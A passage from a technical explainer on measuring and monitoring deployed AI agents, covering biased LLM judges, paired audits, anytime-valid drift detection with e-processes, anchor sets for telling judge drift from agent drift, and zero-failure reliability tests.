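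GPT-5.5 also reviewed 175 patches that passed the tests but that most of the judges rejected, and it agreed with the rejection of 86. Some of the judges' apparent false rejections may therefore be correct, which would fit METR's finding that maintainers reject many patches that pass tests.

Li repeated the analysis on eight agents that use another harness, OpenHands, and found the same link between success and false acceptance. This makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one harness, but the follow-up used the same 250 issues and three judges, and Li planned it after seeing the original results.

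Confident closing messages don't seem to be the cause. In the main experiment, the judges saw only the patch. In a separate experiment, Li added the agent's final message for a random subset of judgments. False acceptance changed by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, and no change was significant. This is evidence against a large average effect when the judge can read the patch, but it is weaker evidence about refund conversations, where much of the judge's information comes from the agent's messages.

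### Customer service and web browsing

Li found the most serious failure on tau-bench, where four judges graded conversations by two older agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each agent had attempted 155 tasks four times. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the database check, but 17.8 points better according to one of the judges, GPT-6 Sol (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1). A company relying on that judge would have confidently chosen the worse agent.

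Under the policy, an agent shouldn't call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations. The database check doesn't test for this rule, but Li prompted the judges to consider whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in about a third of those rejections. It never cited the rule when it rejected GPT-4o's successful conversations.

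GPT-6 Sol's grades were arguably right about the policy and wrong only as a substitute for the database check. The company has to decide whether the rule matters before it can say which agent is better, and no statistical correction can replace that decision. Claude scored higher with the other three judges, as it did on the database check, but their estimates of the retail gap were too large, at between 11 and 21 points.

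Combining the four judges helped on the retail and airline tasks because their errors went in different directions. When Li counted a conversation as successful only if at least three judges accepted it, the error in the comparison fell to 0.5 points for retail and 2.7 for airline. On SWE-bench, a majority vote of the three judges was off by 4.3 points, slightly more than the average single judge, because all three erred in favour of the stronger agents. A company can't know in advance whether its judges will err in the same direction.

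The effects were mildest on AgentRewardBench, a collection of attempts by four web-browsing agents, which human experts labelled for success. Li analysed 1,106 attempts and the verdicts of 15 existing automated graders. Li detected differential error in only 10 of 90 comparisons, 8 of which involved the weakest agent, Llama 3.3. Reusing one agent's error rates for another still raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. All 15 graders were more likely to accept failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, than failures by the other agents on the same tasks. With only four agents, this could be a coincidence, but it led Li to predict the same pattern on SWE-bench before reading the verdicts there.

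Another prediction from the same data failed. On AgentRewardBench, graders were more likely to mistake failed attempts for successes on tasks that other agents had solved, perhaps because these attempts were near misses. On SWE-bench, graders were less likely to make this mistake on such tasks. It is therefore risky to assume that a grader's weaknesses on one kind of work will carry over to another.

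### The cost of a fresh comparison

Li recommends a paired audit, in which the company draws tasks at random, gets reference labels for both versions' attempts at each one, and applies PPI++ to the differences between the versions. As with any fresh random audit, this works even if the judge's errors differ between the two versions.

Using the judge in such an audit only slightly reduces the number of labels needed. With 80 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide from the test results alone. PPI++ narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points, roughly as much as eight extra tasks would. Ordinary prediction-powered inference instead widened it to 19.8 points. On AgentRewardBench, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%.

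The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ reveal which version is better, and the judges were less accurate on those. Under simplifying assumptions, including a judge that treats both versions alike, Li shows that the gain from using a judge shrinks as follows:

gain for a comparison − 1 = (gain for one agent − 1) × (1 − r)/(1 − r′)

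Here r is the correlation between the two versions' successes across tasks, and r′ is the correlation between the judge's errors on one version and its errors on the other. If r is 0.6 and the errors are uncorrelated, the refund judge's maximum gain falls from 2.4 for a single agent to about 1.6 for a comparison of two versions.

A company may therefore need many labels to justify a small upgrade. Suppose two versions get different results on 25% of tasks, and the new one is 5 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement for future tasks, the company would need to label both versions' work on about 780 tasks. A judge as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench would reduce this to about 610, and one like those on SWE-bench to about 740. Determining which version did better on a fixed pool of 500 tasks takes only about 305, but that result applies only to the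 pool, not to future tasks.

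## How can a fall in reliability be detected while the agent runs?

After release, a company keeps checking whether its agent still works as well as it did as new results arrive. An ordinary statistical test keeps its stated error rate only if the company runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Repeated checks therefore require anytime-valid methods, which keep their stated error rate however often the company looks at the data and whenever it stops.

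### Why a daily test raises false alarms

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of requests. Experts label 20 randomly chosen attempts each day, and the company raises an alarm if five or more of them failed. While the failure rate stays at 10%, this rule produces a false alarm on only 4.3% of days. But because the company applies it every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 73% over 30 days and 99% over 100.

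The company could instead test all the results since release. False alarms would then build up more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but a false alarm would still be practically certain if monitoring went on long enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as data came in, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

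Making each test stricter fixes the problem but makes a real fall harder to detect. One common correction gives the test on day i a share of the total error allowance proportional to 1/i². With a total of 5%, the test on day 100 may raise a false alarm only about once in 330,000 times, so it needs very strong evidence. The correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap between successive tests.

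### A bet against "nothing is wrong"

Anytime-valid tests can use a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's failure rate is at most 10%. After each labelled attempt, the gambler's money doubles if the agent failed and shrinks to 8/9 of its value if the agent succeeded. At a failure rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The gambler therefore makes no profit on average, and loses money on average if the rate is lower. A large fortune is evidence that the rate has risen. Ville's inequality limits how often one can appear by luck. If Wₜ is the gambler's money after t labels and the claim is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

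P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, stopping at $20 would leave the gambler with more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, which is impossible in a game with no average profit.

If 7 of the first 20 attempts fail, the gambler has 2⁷ × (8/9)¹³ ≈ $27.70, and the company raises an alarm. If only 2 fail, the gambler has 48 cents. At a true failure rate of 20%, a new bet takes about 75 labels on average to reach $20, or just under four days.

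Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-process. It is never negative, and if the claim is true, its average is at most $1 whenever the gambler stops. To estimate the failure rate, one can run a separate set of bets against every possible rate and rule out a rate once the gambler betting against it has reached $20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, an interval that is updated with each label and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every update. A confidence sequence has to be wider than an ordinary 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only at a single time.

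### Comparing current failures with failures before release

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these tools to monitor a deployed model for a rise in its failure rate:

1. Before release, the company labels a sample of attempts and calculates an upper bound U on the failure rate. The chance that the true rate is above U is at most δ₁.
2. The company chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase it is willing to ignore.
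3. After release, it labels new attempts and keeps updating a lower bound Lₜ on the average failure rate since release. The chance that Lₜ is ever above the true average is at most δ₂.
4. It raises an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long monitoring continues. If 100 of 1,000 attempts failed before release and δ₁ = 2.5%, U is about 12%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the company raises an alarm only when it is confident that the average failure rate since release is above about 17%.

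Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows the failure rate to change from day to day, because it uses a bound designed for a changing average. However, they assume that results are independent. An agent with a mistake in its stored records could violate this assumption by failing on a series of related requests.

The monitor does not respond to harmless shifts because it measures failures, not changes in the requests. If a holiday season brings more gift-card refunds and the agent handles them well, Lₜ stays low. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, using a tolerance of ten points. Of the three distortions they show, only moving the digits sideways consistently raised an alarm, although it looks like the mildest to a person. They also tested a method that detects any departure from the original data pattern, and it behaved much the same whether a slow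 drift was harmful or harmless.

### Adding verdicts from a judge

Expert labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with automated labels. In each round t, experts label a few attempts and a judge labels these and many more. The estimated failure rate for the round is

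r̂ₜ = fₜ + λₜ × (gₜ − hₜ)

Here fₜ is the share of expert-labelled attempts that the experts count as failures, hₜ is the share of those same attempts that the judge counts as failures, and gₜ is the share of the other attempts that the judge counts as failures. This is the PPI++ correction, recomputed in every round. The method averages the estimates over all rounds, subtracts an anytime-valid margin and raises an alarm by the same rule as before.

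The chance of ever raising a false alarm is again at most δ₁ + δ₂, however inaccurate the judge is. The weight λₜ must come from earlier rounds, because a weight chosen after seeing the current results could bias the estimate. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how quickly the method detects a real fall.

In their language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered benchmark questions. Each round had one question with a true label and 15 without, and other language models supplied the automated labels. After round 200, they added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average failure rate since the start passed the permitted limit in round 280. The method that combined true and automated labels raised an alarm around round 500, compared with round 530 for true labels alone.

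The automated labels shortened the delay from about 250 rounds to 220, so about 7,500 automatically labelled answers reduced the number of true labels needed by 30. Better labelling models helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the average alarm came in round 450. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a company that set a stricter limit would wait longer for an alarm.

A poor judge can slow detection because the correction allows a single round's estimate to fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and the margin has to cover this wider range. In another experiment, giving an inaccurate labelling model a fixed weight could do worse than using true labels alone, while basing the weight on recent rounds did about as well as true labels alone.

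#### Why the company still needs fresh expert labels

Without current expert labels, the company can't tell whether the refund judge's errors have changed. A monitor that used only the judge's verdicts would have missed the decline, because those verdicts showed success rising while true success fell.

Zhang and colleagues' main guarantee requires at least one true label in every round. They also describe a version for companies that get labels only in some rounds, but it requires an assumption about how the automated signal's errors change between those rounds. In their image experiment, a method that used no new labels failed to raise any alarm during the test.

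### The average since release hides recent failures

Both monitors track the average failure rate since release, which reacts slowly if the agent has worked well for a long time. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of requests for 100 days and then on 20%. After d more days, the average is

(100 × 10% + d × 20%) / (100 + d)

The average takes another 100 days to reach 15%. If the alarm line is 17%, as in the example with 1,000 attempts before release, the average takes 233 days to reach it, and the lower bound takes longer. After a full year at 10%, the average would take another year to reach even 15%.

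A short fault may never show up in a failure rate averaged over the agent's whole run. The bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning lasted about 15 days. If a fault of that length doubled a hypothetical agent's failure rate from 10% to 20% after 100 normal days, the average over all 115 days would be only 11.3%.

Zhang and colleagues test the average failure rate since the start because they want to detect lasting deterioration. This is reasonable, since replacing or retraining a model is expensive and a brief problem may not justify it. But an agent's good record last winter doesn't help a customer who needs a refund today. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also uses betting, and Zhang and colleagues list it among methods that test the failure rate at each moment instead of the average.

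#### Windows and fresh starts

A company can average only its recent results. The average over the last 30 days passes 15% just 15 days after the failure rate doubles. However, a window holds fewer labels, and checking it every day brings back the problem of repeated tests. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows beforehand.

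The company can also restart the monitor whenever it changes the model, tools or instructions. This removes the old results at the right moment, but only for changes the company knows about. Each restart also adds a chance of a false alarm. With 12 restarts a year and a 5% chance each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year could reach 46%.

#### Starting a new bet with every label

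The betting game has the same weakness as the average. During 100 days at a 10% failure rate, the gambler's $1 typically shrinks to almost nothing, and the money has to grow back before it can reach $20. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every observation and adding up the money in all the bets. The total follows a simple rule:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

Lₙ is the multiplier for the latest label, either 2 or 8/9 in this example, and M, the gambler's total, starts at 0. After n labels, the gambler has put in $n. If nothing is wrong, the average total is no more than the average amount put in, whenever the gambler stops. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches $7,300, a false alarm therefore takes at least 7,300 labels on average. At 20 labels a day, there is at most one false alarm a year on average.

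This gives up the guarantee that there will probably never be a false alarm. If real falls happen twice a year and the detector finds them all, up to a third of its alarms will be false. Shin and colleagues note that a company can keep the stronger guarantee by making later bets smaller, so that the stakes total no more than $1. Detection then gets slower the longer the agent has run without a change.

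The table gives approximate detection times for the invented agent after its failure rate rises from 10% to 20% on day 100. In the last row, the bet that starts with label n has a stake of $1/(n(n + 1)).

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Average days to detection |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from the day of release | 5% chance of ever having one | 86 |
| A new $1 bet with every label | One a year on average | At most 10 |
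| New bets with shrinking stakes | 5% chance of ever having one | At most 21 |

If the change came after ten years instead of 100 days, shrinking the stakes would still detect the change within about 29 days on average. So for this agent, the lifetime guarantee delays detection by only a couple of weeks.

The tolerance has a larger effect. All three methods in the table bet against a failure rate of at most 10%, so they also react to small rises above it. If the company raises the tolerance to 15%, each failure is weaker evidence that the rate has exceeded it. With a new $1 bet at every label, the guaranteed average delay in detecting a 20% failure rate lengthens from 10 days to about 50. A company that wants quick warnings needs a small tolerance or many more labels.

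The detector also needs a sensible baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or receive inputs that adapt to them. It lists many possible sources of drift, including the prompts, model, search system, tools and refusal policy. An alarm shows that failures have become more common but does not identify which of these has changed.

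### Labels that arrive late

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor to accept labels that arrive late and in batches. But it can't react to failures that nobody has labelled yet. If the company learns only after 30 days whether a refund was correct, every detection time above becomes 30 days longer.

Labelling delays can also bias the estimate if they differ between successes and failures. Suppose customers report failures within days, but the company counts an attempt as a success only after 30 days without a complaint. In the first month, every labelled attempt will be a failure. If successes are instead confirmed quickly and failures emerge slowly, the agent will look more reliable than it is. The company can avoid both errors by choosing a random batch of attempts and waiting until it has labels for all of them before adding any to the monitor.

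### Labels chosen by complaints

The company receives complaints without any effort, but customers rarely report refunds paid by mistake. If wrongful refusals stay at 5% of requests while wrongful payments rise from 5% to 15%, the failure rate doubles but complaints barely increase. Complaints can also increase only because the company made complaining easier.

A company can still use complaints if it also reviews a random sample of the other attempts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts lead to complaints. Experts review all 20 and find 15 failures, then review 98 of the other 980, chosen at random, and find 9 failures. Each of these 98 attempts represents ten, so the estimated number of failures is 15 + 9 × 10 = 105, or 10.5%. The complaints alone would have suggested a failure rate of 1.5% if divided by all 1,000 attempts, or 75% if divided by the 20 reviewed. The anytime-valid margin has to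 allow for the larger weights, because one chance failure in the random sample adds ten to the estimated total.

### A fall in one type of task

An overall failure rate can hide a serious problem with a small group of requests. Suppose 5% of requests involve foreign currency, and the agent's failure rate on these jumps from 10% to 70%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 13%. A monitor set to alert above 15% will not trigger, although the agent now fails on most foreign-currency requests.

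The company can run a separate bet for each type of task, but ten bets that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm could have a 40% chance of raising at least one. To keep the total at 5%, it can divide the original $1 equally among the ten bets and raise an alarm when their combined money reaches $20. If only one type gets worse, its 10 cents must grow 200-fold to raise the alarm, but if several get worse together, their winnings add up.

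If the company labels 20 random requests a day, only one of them involves foreign currency. A bet that starts when the agent begins to fail on these requests would take about 13 days to grow 200-fold. Labelling three foreign-currency requests a day would cut this to about four days. The company would then have to give these labels less weight when it estimates the overall failure rate, because foreign-currency requests would be overrepresented.

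### Official guidance

In March 2026, the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It describes the problems in the field but does not prescribe a method.

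Many of those problems affect the monitors described here. Rao and colleagues list the lack of trusted standards, the difficulty of setting baselines and thresholds for action, and reference labels that arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. A workshop participant warned that only unhappy users tend to answer pop-up surveys. The report leaves open how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks.

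Companies therefore have to choose their own baseline, tolerance, false-alarm rate and number of labels, and these choices can greatly change how long detection takes. With the same 20 labels a day, one company could detect a doubling of failures within ten days, while another that tracks the average since release could take most of a year.

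## Was it the agent or the grader that changed?

A company that monitors its agent through a judge's scores can't tell from a lower score whether the agent got worse or the judge got stricter. It may undo a good update if it wrongly blames the agent, and customers keep getting worse service if it wrongly blames the judge. The company also can't assume that a new judge is better than the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges from two model families on four datasets. Only one step, from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size up, gave a robust improvement.

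### Scoring the same attempts again

Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a monitor that distinguishes a change in the agent from a change in the grader. (Jiapeng Li, who ran the SWE-bench experiment on unchanged judges, is a different researcher.) In the monitor's main component, a cheap judge scores every output and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random 30%. An e-process, the betting game from the previous part, tests whether quality has fallen on any topic. This component treats the strong judge's scores as correct, so it can also raise an alarm when that judge becomes stricter.

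The second part uses an anchor set of old outputs that people labelled before monitoring began. After every fifth new output, the current strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again. The anchors and their labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the labels.

Suppose the refund company keeps 200 attempts from release as anchors, of which 145 succeeded and 55 failed. Its original judge accepts about 149 of the 200. If the provider then updates the judge and its false-acceptance rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the judge will accept about 160 of the same 200, whether or not the agent has changed.

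Yitao Li runs a second e-process on this gap. For each rescored anchor, let g = (judge's score − human label + 1)/2, which puts the gap on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g₀ be the original judge's average over all the anchors. A bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ × (g₀ − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the new score. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1. If it has become stricter, g tends to fall below g₀ and the money grows. A second bet, with the sign reversed, detects a more lenient judge. With five scoring criteria there are ten bets, and the alarm goes off when any of them turns $1 into $100. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is then at most 10%.

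A guard-window rule combines the two alarms into one of three verdicts:

- "None" means that neither alarm has gone off.
- "Judge" means that the anchor alarm went off before the main alarm, at most W outputs after it, or without it.
- "System" means that the main alarm went off and the anchor alarm did not follow within W outputs.

If both the agent and the judge have changed and both alarms go off within the window, the verdict is "judge", because the main alarm relied on scores that the company can no longer trust. The company then has to recalibrate the judge and restart the monitor before it can tell whether the agent has changed. A verdict of "system" can also mean that requests got harder or a tool broke, since either can lower the scores as much as a worse agent can.

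### Why the anchors have to be fast

A stricter judge lowers the scores of new outputs and anchors alike, so both e-processes start to grow. If the main alarm goes off more than W outputs before the anchor alarm, the verdict will be "system" and the company will look for a nonexistent fault in the agent.

A more powerful main monitor makes this mistake more likely. In one experiment with a stricter judge, the share of runs with the wrong verdict rose from 3% to 33% as the main monitor used the strong judge more often. A company that improves its main monitor therefore has to rescore anchors more often or widen the window.

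A wider window doesn't reduce accuracy, but it delays the diagnosis. With W = 300, the company has to wait for 300 more outputs after the main alarm before it can attribute the alarm to the system.

### Tests with two changes of judge

Yitao Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries of online posts from the TL;DR dataset. People had already rated both sets. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 outputs with a change after the first 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The monitor used 200 anchors.

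In the first test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The monitor's verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, with "none" in the other 10. Detection was slow, with a median delay of about 500 outputs on HelpSteer2. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 outputs, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

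The rule didn't attribute a change to the system in any of these runs, but this is weak evidence that the rule works. The main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge couldn't have triggered it.

In the second, harder test, the judge's model stayed the same, but a new prompt told it to penalise every error and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On HelpSteer2, the verdict was wrongly "system" in 29 of 120 runs with a window of 50 outputs. With a window of 300, it was wrongly "system" in 10 runs and "judge" in the other 110. On TL;DR, the prompt lowered scores more, so the anchor alarm went off sooner, and all 120 verdicts were "judge" with the wider window. The paper's abstract reports this as 240 out of 240, but its results table covers 120 runs.

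In half of these runs, quality had also fallen. The paper counts "judge" as correct there, which is how its rule is meant to work, but a company that took the verdict to mean the agent had not got worse would overlook a real decline. When only quality fell, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR, and most of the remaining runs were misses.

The rule was nearly useless with the smaller, slower anchor set. When Yitao Li artificially lowered the judge's scores, the rule wrongly gave "system" as the source of the change in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

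For comparison, Yitao Li also ran an ordinary z-test on a rolling window of anchor scores after every new score. When nothing had changed, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams. The e-process did so in about 3%.

The monitor cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. Running the cheap judge on every output accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that, running the strong judge on a sample for about 30, and the anchors for about 20. With the widest window, the cost on HelpSteer2 rose to about 70%. These figures exclude the human labels for the anchors. A version that cost only 21% missed most drops in quality.

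*Who Drifted* is a preprint by one author, and its data contain no agent attempts. Long attempts with many tool calls would cost more to rescore, and a judge's verdicts on them may be noisier. The anchor e-process also combines all topics, so it could easily miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as foreign-currency refunds.

### Stable but wrong

Jiapeng Li's more basic objection is that anchors can show that a judge still grades old outputs as it did before, but not how accurate it is on a new agent's outputs. The SWE-bench experiment showed that an unchanged judge may accept far more failed patches from one agent than from another.

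Suppose nobody changes the refund company's judge, but its false-acceptance rate rises to 0.40 because the agent's failures have become more convincing. True success falls to 65.8% while the dashboard shows 76.2%, as in the earlier example. The judge still accepts 149 of the 200 anchors, because they are old attempts. The main monitor raises no alarm either, because the judged success rate has gone up. The verdict is "none", although the agent's true success rate has dropped by nearly seven points.

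The opposite mistake is also possible. On tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had completed more of them. If a company that used this judge replaced GPT-4o with Claude, its scores would fall while the anchors stayed steady. The company would get the verdict "system" and might go back to the agent that completes fewer tasks.

The objection is consistent with Yitao Li's result that only a change in the judge can shift the anchor scores, but it means that a company also needs fresh audit samples. An audit would show that the refund agent's success rate had fallen and the judge's false-acceptance rate had risen, but not why the judge's rate had risen. The anchors help identify the cause. If the judge now accepts 160 of them, the judge has changed, and if it still accepts 149, the rise comes from the agent's new attempts or the requests.

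### Running the old and new judges side by side

If the old judge is still available, the company can run both judges on the same current attempts. This splits the change in the reported success rate into two parts:

new judge now − old judge then = (new judge now − old judge now) + (old judge now − old judge then)

Suppose the refund company's judge did change. The old judge would now accept 69.3% of attempts, so the change of judge added 6.9 points to the reported rate. The old judge's acceptance rate fell by 5.1 points, and dividing that fall by its J of 0.75 gives a true decline of about 6.8 points.

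This comparison needs no new human labels, but its last step assumes that the old judge's error rates still hold for current attempts. The comparison also can't show which judge is more accurate.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three updates of open-weight judges by having the old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient, so newer judges are not always stricter. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different assessment of each one.

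The new version of Gemma was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Opposite shifts like these can cancel in an average, so Yitao Li's e-process, which tracks an average gap, can miss them. For example, if the refund judge's false-acceptance rate rose to 0.40 while its true-acceptance rate fell from 0.95 to 0.874, it would still accept about 149 of the 200 anchors, even though J had dropped from 0.75 to 0.47. The company can avoid missing such changes by running separate bets for anchors labelled as successes and as failures.

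Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before it goes into use. The company should reject the judge if most of its scores are identical or if it barely separates good examples from bad ones. If its ranking differs from the old judge's by more than repeated scoring would explain, the company should rescore its old data or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, the company can adjust the new scores to the old scale. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the test needs more validation.

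They also found that anchors can give the wrong size for a change. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors, but by 0.73 on a larger pool of proposals. For Gemma, the difference was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the pool, though those estimates are too imprecise to establish that they differ. A company should therefore use anchors to detect a change of judge, and use the agent's current attempts to measure how much that change affects the reported rate.

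### Running the old agent on current requests

In the refund example, the agent never changed. Its success rate fell because customers brought harder requests. If the company had updated the agent in the meantime, it might easily have blamed the update for the drop.

It could check by running the old agent on a sample of current requests and having experts grade both agents' work. If both succeed about 66% of the time, the update did not cause the drop. If the old agent still succeeds 72.5% of the time, the update probably did. This is essentially the paired audit that Jiapeng Li recommends, with current requests as the tasks.

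The company has to keep the old agent working, including its harness and instructions, and it can't do this if the provider has withdrawn the model. The old agent must also work on copies of the company's systems, so the comparison has the same limits as a shadow run. If both agents do worse than before, the cause could be harder requests, a changed tool or a new policy.

In the table below, "partly" means that a check can show that something has changed but not what.

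| What changed | Anchors | Fresh audit | Old and new judges side by side | Old and new agents on current requests, graded by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The agent became less capable | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| The requests, tools or company policy | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| The agent's failures became more convincing | No | Partly | No | Yes, if the judge also grades both agents |
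| The experts' own standards | No | No | No | No |

### How exam boards handle the same problem

Exam boards use a method called trend scoring for the last row. When they reuse an essay question, they have current raters rescore some of the old essays and compare the results with the original scores. *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013) describes a study of this kind for an English test. A company can do the same by mixing some old attempts into each audit without telling the experts which ones are old.

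The choice of old answers matters, as Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) discuss in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. For example, the refund judge's new false-acceptance rate raises the acceptance rate more when more of the answers are failures. The increase is 5.5 points on the anchors, 27.5% of which are failures, and 6.9 points on current attempts, 34% of which are failures.

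Anchors come from equating, which makes scores on different versions of an exam comparable. Lord (1954), in *Equating Test Scores*, considered two tests given to different groups of people, all of whom also took a third, "anchor" test. In common-item equating, the anchor is a set of questions that appears in both versions. If this year's students average six points more than last year's but do equally well on the shared questions, the new version is probably about six points easier. For a judge, the shared items are old attempts, and the company measures the judge's strictness instead of the exam's difficulty.

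Equating fails if the shared questions have become easier or harder. Kolen (2025), in *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods*, gives the example of a student whose score may rise only because they have seen the questions before. A judge may also have seen the anchors in training. Zhang and Yang found that the new version of Qwen recognised 29% of their research proposals, and the old version 12%. This doesn't prove that the proposals were in the new version's training data, but a company would be safer using its own private attempts as anchors than using a public dataset.

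Anchors can also become outdated. Once the retailer shortens its return period, some refunds that experts labelled correct count as mistakes. A judge given the new policy will rightly reject them, which may set off the anchor alarm. Yitao Li proposes relabelling the anchors periodically, but how often is still an open question.

*Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding test questions that work differently for different groups, warns that one badly chosen anchor can hide changes in some questions and create apparent changes in others. Some procedures start with a provisional set of anchors, remove those that behave differently from the rest, and repeat until the set is stable. A company should be careful about copying this, because the anchors it removes may be evidence that the judge has changed. That is the probable explanation if most of the anchors shift.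 If only a few shift and all of them involve late refunds, their labels are probably out of date.

Before the company replaces old anchors, it should have the same version of the judge score both the old and new sets. Otherwise, a difference between the sets could look like a change in the judge.

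## How much evidence does a claim of very high reliability need?

The refund agent in the earlier examples fails on more than a quarter of requests, so a few hundred expert labels are enough to measure its failure rate. An agent that pays suppliers may have to fail less than once in 1,000 tasks before a company lets it work unattended. At that rate, a test of ordinary size will often produce no failures, and the company has to decide how much evidence of reliability that result provides.

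### Tests without a failure

If an agent fails at rate f and its tasks are independent, it completes n tasks without failure with probability (1 − f)^n. To claim a failure rate below f with confidence 1 − α, the company needs enough tasks to bring this probability down to α. Setting (1 − f)^n = α and solving for n gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − f)

With f = 0.001 and α = 0.05, n is 2,995. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/f, which is known as the rule of three. Similarly, after n tasks without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. An agent that really solved all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified could still fail on up to 0.6% of similar problems.

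If the agent fails once during the test, the company needs about 4,740 tasks to make the same claim. The company has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If it stops after 2,995 tasks when there are no failures but continues to 4,740 when there is one, an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The test also often rejects agents that meet the requirement. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without failure. Even an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

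A low failure rate per task can still mean frequent failures over a longer period. An agent that fails one task in 1,000 on average has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 varied tasks without failure. Musa and Ackerman's example of a complete reliability claim was a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 hours without failure. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes 598 separate 1,000-hour runs, all without failure.

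### When failures come in groups

Failures often share a cause. For example, if the agent misreads a supplier's contract at the start of a session, it may get several payments wrong. Zhao warns that such dependence can make 2,000 observations far less informative than 2,000 independent trials.

The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks in a session and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same session. With sessions of 10 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the company needs about 8,390 tasks instead of 2,995.

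For a test without failures, this factor is the most that could be needed, and it is needed in full when failures come in twos and threes. If instead a fifth of sessions succeed or fail as a whole and tasks in the other sessions are independent, the correlation is the same but about 3,660 tasks are enough. A company that has seen no failures can't tell which pattern applies, so it has to rely on past failures of similar agents or use the larger number of tasks.

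Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for testing new ones. A company could reach 3,000 attempts by running 50 tasks 60 times each. But if the agent always fails at a kind of task that makes up 1% of production, a random sample of 50 tasks will miss that kind 61% of the time. When it does, the agent will pass with ten times the permitted failure rate.

### Rare failures among many false alarms

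Because experts are expensive, the company might want a judge to check the 2,995 tasks. But the refund judge, for example, wrongly rejects 5% of successes. If one attempt in 1,000 fails, then of every 1,000 attempts it will flag about 50 successes and at most one failure.

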